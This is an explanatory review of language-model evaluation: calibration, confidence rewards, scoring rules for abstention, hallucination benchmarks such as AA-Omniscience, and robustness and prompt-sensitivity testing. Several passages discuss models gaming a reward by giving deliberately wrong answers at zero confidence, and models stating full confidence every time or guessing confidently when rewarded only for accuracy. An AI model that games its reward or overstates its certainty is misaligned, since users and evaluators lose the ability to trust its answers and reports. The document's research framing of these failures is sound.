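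They tested this in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. The type of post-training mattered in a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B. The version post-trained only to imitate good answers, with the same kind of loss as pretraining, stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO) did not. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

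Reasoning also worsened calibration in pretrained models, but by making them underconfident. On school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, yet many individual replies disagreed with it. If 30 of 50 replies to each problem give the right answer, confidence is 0.6, but the most common answer is right 100% of the time.

Developers can repair some of the damage that preference training does to calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens all the probabilities by the same factor, improved calibration in two DPO-trained models. Further training aimed at calibration improved it more.

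### Reasoning models on hard questions

The most prominent public record of stated confidence is the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Models answer each question and state their confidence. The leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. When the benchmark came out, models had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracies below 10%.

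After a September 2026 update, calibration errors on the leaderboard ranged from 20 to 89 points. The top model had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have an error of 45. The second- and third-placed models had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but errors of 20 and 51. The third was barely better calibrated than a model that is always certain, which would have an error of 54 at that accuracy. Scale Labs ranks models by accuracy alone and lists no calibration error for one of the newest, Sonnet 5.5.

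These figures probably overstate the errors users would see on ordinary questions. The exam included only questions that several leading models of the time had failed to answer correctly, which favours questions that models get wrong with confidence. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse also suggested in 2025 that the reference answers to about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly and confidently would get a worse calibration score for it.

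Training can also change when confidence is useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways on the same mathematics problems. The first version learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The second, trained by on-policy distillation, wrote its own solutions while the larger model corrected its token probabilities. The third was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured a few possible next tokens.

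Before any reasoning, the reinforcement learning version's confidence was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.32. The distilled version reached 0.64. After reasoning, only the reinforcement learning version benefited from filtering by confidence. Taking a majority vote among its most confident 10% of solutions raised its accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter lowered accuracy by about five points in each of the other two versions. These tests measure how well confidence ranks problems or solutions, not whether answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and two of the four benchmarks are small competition sets. Still, the results show that rewarding correct answers need not remove all useful information from a model's probabilities.

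### Rewarding truthful confidence

If the reward causes the problem, developers can change the reward. Damani and colleagues had a model state its confidence *q* along with each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward for correctness:

reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is:

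p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score itself, the model does best when its stated confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is right. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.40. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore gains nothing by choosing an answer it knows is wrong and giving it zero confidence, which would earn 0.

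If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. This trick would also work if the reward combined correctness with a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

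The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
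|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) add up to 1 on both kinds of test, as happens when a model states 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC of 0.50 fits this explanation. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only because it got more answers right. The Brier penalty almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and raised AUROC to 0.69, while lowering accuracy by less than one point.

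The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar questions, where stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. A second experiment, with training on mathematics, had similar results. ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other questions, though accuracy on those other questions fell from 52.5% to 50.9%.

The new reward improved calibration more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty that came with it. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. On familiar questions, a simpler remedy was almost as good. Training a separate model to judge the ordinary model's answers gave an ECE of 0.07, but this approach requires running two models.

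### What a model learns when it predicts its own accuracy

The weaker results on unfamiliar questions may mean that such training teaches a model which kinds of question it tends to answer well, rather than how to recognise its mistakes. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined this in ten small open-weight models. Before answering multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, each model had to estimate its accuracy, defined as the probability it would give to the right option. The researchers trained an added layer, along with small adjustments to the rest of the model, to predict this probability, and tested the predictions on topics outside the training set.

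The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it. Part of the increase may come from reading the confidence as a number from an added layer instead of asking the models to state it in words.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option, whether or not that option is correct. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is about 0.88.

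In most of the science and medicine tests, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, they had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing, although it often scored lower than that because it firmly preferred a wrong option. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. But when the researchers tested arithmetic-trained models on science or medical questions, the predictions followed consistency again.

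Across all the questions, predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data. Models also learned to track consistency before accuracy. This is probably because a model's false beliefs can be as firm as its true ones, and nothing inside the model distinguishes them. Training can teach a model that it often gets a certain type of question wrong, but this doesn't help with types that weren't in the training data. The study didn't cover larger models or questions that require reasoning, so the findings may not extend to them.

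*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a similar limit when models predicted their own behaviour. Given a record of a model's past behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that model's future behaviour with a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the model's own predictions. Models also did no better with their own records than with those of other models, so the useful information was in the records and models showed no special insight into themselves.

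### Confidence under distraction

A model that is confident in a wrong answer might still waver when challenged. In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea add a misleading hint to the question, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer, and lower the model's confidence score if the hint shifts its response. The method needs one extra query for each option the model did not choose.

The reliability score combines two measurements. Prediction instability, μ, is the total confidence of the changed answers divided by the number of hints. Confidence instability, δ, is the difference between the original confidence and the average confidence under the hints. The score is (1 − μ) / δ, with a tiny constant added to δ to avoid division by zero. For example, if a model gives an answer with 0.9 confidence, switches to another answer with 0.8 confidence after one hint, and keeps its original answer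 with 0.7 confidence after a second, then μ is 0.4, δ is 0.15 and the score is 4. If it kept its answer both times, with an average confidence of 0.89, it would score 100.

A rising curve converts this score into a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the original confidence. The researchers fit the curve on 200 questions with known answers from each task. Because the factor is never above 1, the method can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence. The formula can also overrate a model that changes its answers. A model that switched answers after both hints with 0.899 confidence would score about 101, because its confidence barely moved, and so would look as reliable as the model that never switched.

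*CaliDist* reduced average ECE from 0.23 to 0.07 across seven datasets and six models. On one task with four options, it needed only three extra queries and had an ECE of 0.06 to 0.08, against 0.28 for a version of the method that measures agreement among 15 samples. However, *CaliDist* was fitted on 200 labelled questions, and the agreement method had none to learn from. *CaliDist* had only a small advantage over two standard corrections fitted on the same 200 questions. On one task, the ECEs were 0.028 for *CaliDist* and 0.033 and 0.035 for the corrections, one of which had a better Brier score than *CaliDist*.

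The stronger evidence for the method is that it improved confidence ranking, which simply rescaling confidence can't do. For Qwen3 8B, AUROC rose on all four datasets tested, for example from 0.61 to 0.71 on questions from Yahoo Answers. The method did little for commercial models' stated confidence, so it helps least where testers have only the model's text to work with. Average ECE for GPT-4o Mini was 0.119 before the correction and between 0.109 and 0.122 after it, depending on the type of hint.

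### Four kinds of miscalibration

All these methods compare confidence with correctness. Hu and colleagues argue that calibration should cover much more, and distinguish four kinds of miscalibration.

| Kind | What the tester examines | What it should match | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Repeated outputs | Probabilities set by the prompt | Choosing 7 over 60% of the time as a "random" number from 1 to 10 |
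| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | Whether the claim is correct | Confidently counting two Rs in "strawberry" |
| Distributional | The variety of outputs | The range of valid answers | Giving Black characters the same few slang words |
| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its ability or of an action's value | Actual success or benefit | Spending a thousand tokens on 2 + 3 |

Hu and colleagues base their case on what the rows have in common: in each, a tester can ask what distribution the model produces and what distribution it should produce. Some of these failures also share a cause in post-training. A reward that moves all the probability to answer A makes the model overconfident and its answers less varied. Hu and colleagues add that fixing the failures separately tends to move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a developer builds one model for facts and another for fiction,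 something still has to judge which of them can handle a request.

They discuss the objection that the causes differ. A preference for the number 7 may come from human habits in the training text, while a wrong fact may come from a gap in knowledge. They reply that they offer their framework as a diagnostic tool and don't claim a single cause or cure. But they also write that lasting progress requires treating a common root, the model's inability to represent its own uncertainty. The framework can't support that stronger claim, because describing these problems in the same way doesn't show that they have the same cause.

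A model can also pass one of these tests and fail another. If a model is told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, it may state that figure correctly but produce a very different share of heads when asked to simulate tosses. A good score for stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that the model will sample accurately.

The targets also differ in kind. A claim can be checked against an answer key, but someone has to decide what range of characters a story generator should produce, and people may reasonably disagree. Decisions about when to act depend on how much harm a mistake would do as well as on confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence can reasonably answer a quiz question but should not choose a drug dose. Hu and colleagues note that a model may express low confidence and answer anyway because its developers favoured responsiveness. Its confidence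 may then be accurate and its decision still wrong, so using one word for both would make it unclear which needs fixing.

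## How scoring rules reward guessing

A model that is unsure of an answer can give its best guess or abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

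Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. On a test that counts only right answers, a random date would earn about 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the zero for "I don't know".

Small gains from guessing can decide a ranking. Suppose Model X answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. Model Y answers 65, gets 55 right and abstains on the other 35. X leads on accuracy by 60% to 55%. If the test deducts one point for each error, X scores 60 − 40 = 20 and Y scores 55 − 10 = 45. Y could match X's accuracy by guessing on the 35 questions it skipped and getting five right. A ranking by accuracy would reward those guesses even though the other 30 would be wrong.

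### Setting a penalty for errors

A tester can choose the penalty so that answering pays only above a given level of confidence, t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for an answer with probability p of being right is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is one point at a threshold of 0.5, three at 0.75 and nine at 0.9. Kalai and colleagues print two for 0.75 by mistake. A threshold of zero gives ordinary accuracy scoring.

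| Threshold | Penalty per error | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −35 |

At the highest penalty, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Y was right on 85% of the questions it answered, which isn't enough when an error loses nine points. If the instructions had stated the penalty, Y could have given only its most confident answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore want testers to state the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question. Similarly, India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates know the rule in advance.

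If the threshold is stated, a tester can also run the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more often as the penalty for errors rises. A model has what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration if it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains otherwise. Unlike the Brier score, this test doesn't require the model to attach a probability to its answer.

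A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain but doesn't identify which answers are likely to be wrong. At a threshold of 0.9, a model that is 95% confident in every answer but right 60% of the time would still answer every question and score −300, the same as X.

### Do benchmarks keep hallucination alive?

Kalai and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain why hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods, persist despite years of work to remove them. They argue that pretraining, for statistical reasons, produces a model that makes some false statements. Post-training could teach the model to express doubt instead, they say, but developers want high scores on the main benchmarks, which favour guessing.

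Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a passable reply that contains a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues conclude that more hallucination tests won't solve the problem, because a model that abstains when it should will score lower on all the other tests. They propose adding error penalties to the established benchmarks. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, since a model can still gain by guessing when a search finds nothing.

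The mathematics is undisputed, but it only identifies the best strategy for a test-taker who knows the scoring rule and cares only about the score. Applying it to real models requires two further assumptions: that developers train or select models for these scores, and that the resulting habit of guessing carries over to ordinary conversations. Both are plausible, but the paper supports them only with its survey of benchmarks and a comparison with students who bluff in exams, and does not test them experimentally. The closest experimental evidence comes from Damani and colleagues, whose model learned to state full confidence every time when rewarded only for correctness. That result shows the effect of a training reward, which a developer can change even if leaderboards keep their current scoring rules.

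The right penalty for a wrong answer is also hard to choose. A wrong drug dose can kill someone, while a faulty software patch may do little harm if a developer's tests will catch it. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the use and that testers can't tailor it to every case. They argue that an arbitrary threshold is still fair if the instructions state it. That answers the complaint about fairness, but a ranking at one threshold may still be a poor guide for someone whose errors would do much more or much less harm.

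Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, as the paper acknowledges. It treats a date off by a day like one off by a century, and a biography with one false sentence like one that is false throughout. It also misses other ways a model can express doubt, such as leaving out a detail or asking a question.

### Why rare facts lead to invention

The first part of the argument builds on a theorem from Kalai and Vempala (2023), *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns models that have only been pretrained, and does not depend on how they are scored.

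Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. A model that matches the training text must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements about people whose birthdays aren't in that text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones, and nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

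Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For facts without a pattern, they prove that, with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, only once. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from the training text. To calculate δ, a tester picks a probability cutoff and compares how often the training text and the model's output fall above that cutoff. If s is 20%, E is 364 wrong dates, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

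A more general result in the paper covers other errors too. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. They show that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate if wrong statements far outnumber valid ones and δ is small. If the classifier does no better than chance, nearly everything the model generates on the subject will be wrong.

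A model that abstains can avoid these limits because its δ can be large. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". The program never hallucinates, but its output doesn't resemble ordinary text, in which people state birthdays far more often than they admit to not knowing them. Its δ is therefore large, and the formula no longer requires any errors. Pretraining keeps δ small because a mismatch with the training text raises the loss, but post-training can move probability from invented dates to "I don't know".

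In the theorem, "calibrated" therefore means that a model's output matches its training text, whereas the term usually means that a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. A model can decline every question about obscure birthdays and still be calibrated in the usual sense, for example by being right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

*Innovation* (2026) sets out other limits of the original theorem. The theorem covers only text that a model generates without a prompt, and it has no independent notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the body of text the training data came from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that is not in Wikipedia.

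### The AA-Omniscience test

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a prominent benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise errors. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has a short, exact answer. For example, one asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

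Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but doesn't say how much an error costs. Another language model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of replies in these four groups, the firm calculates:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

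Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The index, which the firm now calls the Net Score, subtracts one point per error, so answering raises a model's expected score when its confidence is above 50%. Model X scores 20 and Model Y scores 45. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of these that it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. Model X answered all 40 of these questions wrongly, a rate of 100%, while Model Y answered 10 of its 45 wrongly, a rate of 22%.

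The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of answers that are false, which is 40% for X and 15% for Y. It can also be high for a very good model. A model that answered all 100 questions and got 95 right would have a rate of 100%, despite making half as many errors as Y.

In the first results, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, with Claude 4.1 Opus highest at 4.8. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, answered 39% of the questions correctly, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Those figures imply an index of about −10. The questions were all in English, and Jackson and colleagues warn that having GPT-5 write them may have favoured related models.

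Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026. According to the firm, it has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become too easy, and its scores can't be compared with those from the earlier version. The table shows v1.1 results as of December 2026. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Net Score | Hallucination rate |
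|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 67 | about 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, xhigh | 78% | 65 | about 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 77% | 64 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | at most about 66% | at most 64 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | at most about 66% | at most 64 | 4% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published ones. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 was right on 79% of the questions, and its Net Score of 67 means it was wrong on about 12%. Dividing that 12% by the 21% it didn't get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, though because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%. The two Gemini models had the lowest hallucination rates but weren't among the top three on Net Score. With a rate of 4%, they would have needed an accuracy above about 66% to get there.

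Fable therefore answered more questions correctly and also guessed far more often when it lacked the correct answer. It has the higher Net Score because its extra right answers outnumber its extra errors. The order could change if the penalty for each error were more than one point.

Hallucination rates can also fall sharply from one model to the next. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by four points. In OpenAI's own testing, the rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with Astra (The Next Web, 2026). The two sets of figures come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. Even on a single test, the rate depends on the denominator. Y's ten errors are 10% of all questions, 15% of its answers and 22% of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

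These results complicate Kalai and colleagues' explanation. Developers face much the same accuracy benchmarks, yet their models range from 4% to more than 50% on this test, so something besides the benchmarks must also affect how often a model guesses. The results are compatible with a weaker version of the argument, in which accuracy benchmarks encourage guessing but developers can resist that pressure.

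### The cost of abstaining too often

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining questions it could have answered. Artificial Analysis reported that in June 2026 MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the test, at 1%. In December another small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third lowest, at 8%. Jackson and colleagues found that smaller models generally know fewer of the answers, so these low rates probably come more from frequent abstention than from knowledge.

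Suppose a cautious Model Z takes the same 100-question test as X and Y, but answers only 20 questions and gets 19 right. The last column of the table shows how much each model's results would add to its score on the firm's Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net Score | Index points, out of 15 |
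|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 | 6.0 |
| Y | 55 | 10 | 35 | 22% | 45 | 9.4 |
| Z | 19 | 1 | 80 | 1% | 18 | 6.8 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 5.0 |

Z has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the three models that answer any questions. Its Net Score is lower than that of X, which guesses at everything, but Z still gets more index points. A model that never answers gets a third of the available points, because the index rewards a low hallucination rate separately from accuracy.

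The Net Score has a similar weakness on hard questions. A model that always abstained would have come fourth among the 36 models in the first results. Jackson and colleagues point out that no real model came close to always abstaining, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0, ahead of one that never answered.

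Whether an abstention is excessive depends on how likely the model was to answer correctly. With a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, declining a question that the model had a 70% chance of getting right lowers its score by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, while declining one with a 20% chance raises it by 0.6. A tester can estimate these chances by asking the declined questions again and requiring an answer. If Y then got five of its 35 right, abstaining would have raised its score by 25 points, whereas if it got 25 right, abstaining would have lowered its score by 15.

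## How robustness is measured

Tests of accuracy and calibration usually ask a model each question in only one form. Robustness tests make small, controlled changes to the question, called perturbations, such as adding typing errors, and check whether the model still answers correctly. The model's answer should stay the same under some perturbations and change under others, and the two kinds need different tests.

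### Invariance and equivariance

An invariance test changes the input in a way that does not affect the right answer. A model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia should still do so when the user types "waht is teh capital of australia". An equivariance test makes a small edit that does affect the right answer, and the model's answer should change with it. For example, replacing "gripping" with "tedious" in a short film review changes the correct label from positive to negative.

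A model can do well when a test adds typos to questions but badly when a test edits questions to reverse the correct answer. For example, typos never change the answers of a model that says "yes" to every question, but that model can never answer both the original and the edited question correctly.

To measure invariance, HELM altered the text in ways that ordinary users might. A program puts the text in lower case, contracts phrases such as "it is" to "it's", and turns each space into one, two or three spaces. It also tries to misspell each word with a probability of 0.1, using Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. Many words aren't on the list, so it misspells fewer than one word in ten. The anatomy question from MMLU might begin "which  of teh following   terms describes". Liang and colleagues applied all four changes together, which took fewer queries but means that the scores don't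 show which change made performance worse. They left out adversarial attacks, where a program queries the model repeatedly to find the wording that hurts performance most, because these would have taken too many queries.

Equivariance tests are harder to produce because no general rule gives the new right answer. HELM relied on contrast sets, which are edited questions written by the people who made the original datasets. It used them for IMDB film reviews and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. On IMDB, typos and similar changes only slightly lowered many models' accuracy, but the contrast sets lowered the score of GLM, one of the most accurate models on that dataset, by more than 8%.

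All the models did much worse on the BoolQ contrast sets than on the original questions. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, got 55% of the original questions right, but only 3.6% when it also had to get the edited versions right. Random guessing would get both a question and one edited version right about 25% of the time. GPT-J's score suggests that it often gave the same answer to a question after it was edited, though having several edited versions of a question would also lower the score.

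The way a model encodes text affects how much typos lower its accuracy. Most models can split a word that is misspelled or in capitals into different, rarer tokens than its usual form. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) compared a conventional model with one that builds up each word from its individual bytes. The two did about equally well on the original tests, but putting the prompts in capitals lowered the conventional model's accuracy three times as much as the other model's.

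Results from different studies are hard to compare because researchers tend to write their own perturbation programs, so "typos" in one study may not be the same edits as "typos" in another. *perturber* (2026) addresses this problem with a shared library of 68 perturbations.

### Worst-case accuracy

HELM scores robustness by the worst case. For each question, the tester takes the lowest score the model received on any variant, and then averages these lowest scores over all *N* questions:

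worst-case accuracy = (1/N) × Σ (lowest score among the variants of question i)

If answers are simply right or wrong, this is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every tested variant.

The result depends heavily on the number of variants. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on each of five variants. If its errors are independent, it gets all five right on about 77% of the questions (0.95⁵). If all the errors fall on the same questions, the figure is 95%, and if no two errors fall on the same question, it is 75%.

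| Variants, each 95% right | Errors on the same questions | Independent errors | Errors never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 0% |

Worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers every variant of it correctly, so the score depends on how many variants the tester tries. A model that answers each variant correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would score 36% on 20 variants. Two models can therefore be compared only on the same set of variants. A low score also doesn't prove that the new wording caused the errors. A model that makes random mistakes 5% of the time would score 77% if it answered the identical question five times. A tester can separate random mistakes from the effect of wording by asking the unchanged question as many times as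 the altered one and comparing the scores.

TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had one of the steep drops that Liang and colleagues highlight. Its score on NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts, fell from 72.6%, the third best, to 38.9% when HELM added typos and extra spaces and put the text in lower case. Models typically lost much less, between 5 and 10 points on the question-answering scenarios. NarrativeQA scores replies by how much their words overlap with a reference answer, so a model could lose credit for copying a misspelled word from the passage even if it understood the question.

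### Sensitivity to the prompt

The score also depends on the tester's choices, including the instructions, the solved examples and the layout of the options. OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when each option had a separate prompt and the program chose the one to which the model gave the highest probability. It scored 30.2% on the same questions when a single exam-style prompt listed all the options. HELM also tested a third method, which used separate prompts but corrected each option's probability for how likely the model found that option without the question.

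The best layout for one model could be the worst for another. Liang and colleagues found this on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense and basic science:

| Layout | OPT | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Separate prompts, corrected | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| All options in one prompt | 30.9% | 69.6% |

With separate prompts the two models look equally good, but with an exam-style prompt they are almost 39 points apart.

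The choice of solved examples mattered less on the whole. For 24 of 28 models, the typical difference between the best and worst of HELM's three sets was under three points. But some differences were much larger. On questions about Wikipedia passages, for example, OpenAI's davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets.

Further work on prompt formats, including a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues, helped make prompt sensitivity a common criticism of language models. *POSIX* (2024) proposed an index of prompt sensitivity and objected that developers often announced new models without analysing it. Prompt sensitivity can affect rankings as well as scores. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

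### How much of the sensitivity comes from marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that last result in *Flaw or Artifact?* and argue that the problem often lies in the scoring rather than in the models. Many evaluation programs score a multiple-choice question by taking the option the model gives the highest probability, without reading its full reply. Others search the reply for a fixed pattern, such as "Answer: C", and may count a right answer as wrong if a new prompt leads the model to write "the third option is correct" instead.

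To test this, Hua and colleagues ran four small open models and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of asking for a reply. The models always chose the most likely next token, so chance contributed little to the differences.

Wherever they could, the researchers marked the answers both by each benchmark's conventional method and with a language model as judge. The judge was given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply meant the same thing as the reference answer.

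The marking method made a large difference for Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy under conventional marking ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable across templates, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

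On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional program already recognised equivalent ways of writing an answer, and the two methods gave nearly the same correlation, about 0.96. This suggests that rigid marking causes the problem and that fixing it doesn't always require a language model.

Some sensitivity remained. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the judge raised the correlation for the four open models only from 0.15 to 0.50. For each benchmark, people also checked one model's replies to 50 questions. For 73% of the questions, the replies were either all right or all wrong across the 12 templates. The figure was 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but only 52% on GPQA Diamond.

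Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence that templates have little effect. But for more than a quarter of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Average accuracy can hide such changes: if one template causes errors only on questions 1 to 10 and another only on questions 11 to 20, their accuracy is the same, although their results differ on 20 questions. The 73% also includes any questions that the model got wrong with every template, so if there are any, worst-case accuracy in this sample is below 73%.

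The experiment therefore shows that large swings in average scores can come from marking, but it doesn't show that individual answers are stable. Rigid marking can also be useful, because software that expects a single letter may fail on "the third option" even though a person would understand it. Leaderboards still use both approaches. Artificial Analysis, for example, lists in its methodology a pattern-matching rule for multiple-choice answers and a language model that checks whether two answers are equivalent.

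### Consistency over repeated runs

A model can also give different answers to exactly the same prompt, because most products add some randomness to its choice of words. Testers can measure how often this causes errors with pass^k, the probability that a model is right in all of *k* runs. Yao and colleagues used it in τ-bench (2024), a test of agents that use tools while dealing with a user. If each run is right with probability p and the runs are independent:

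pass^k = pᵏ

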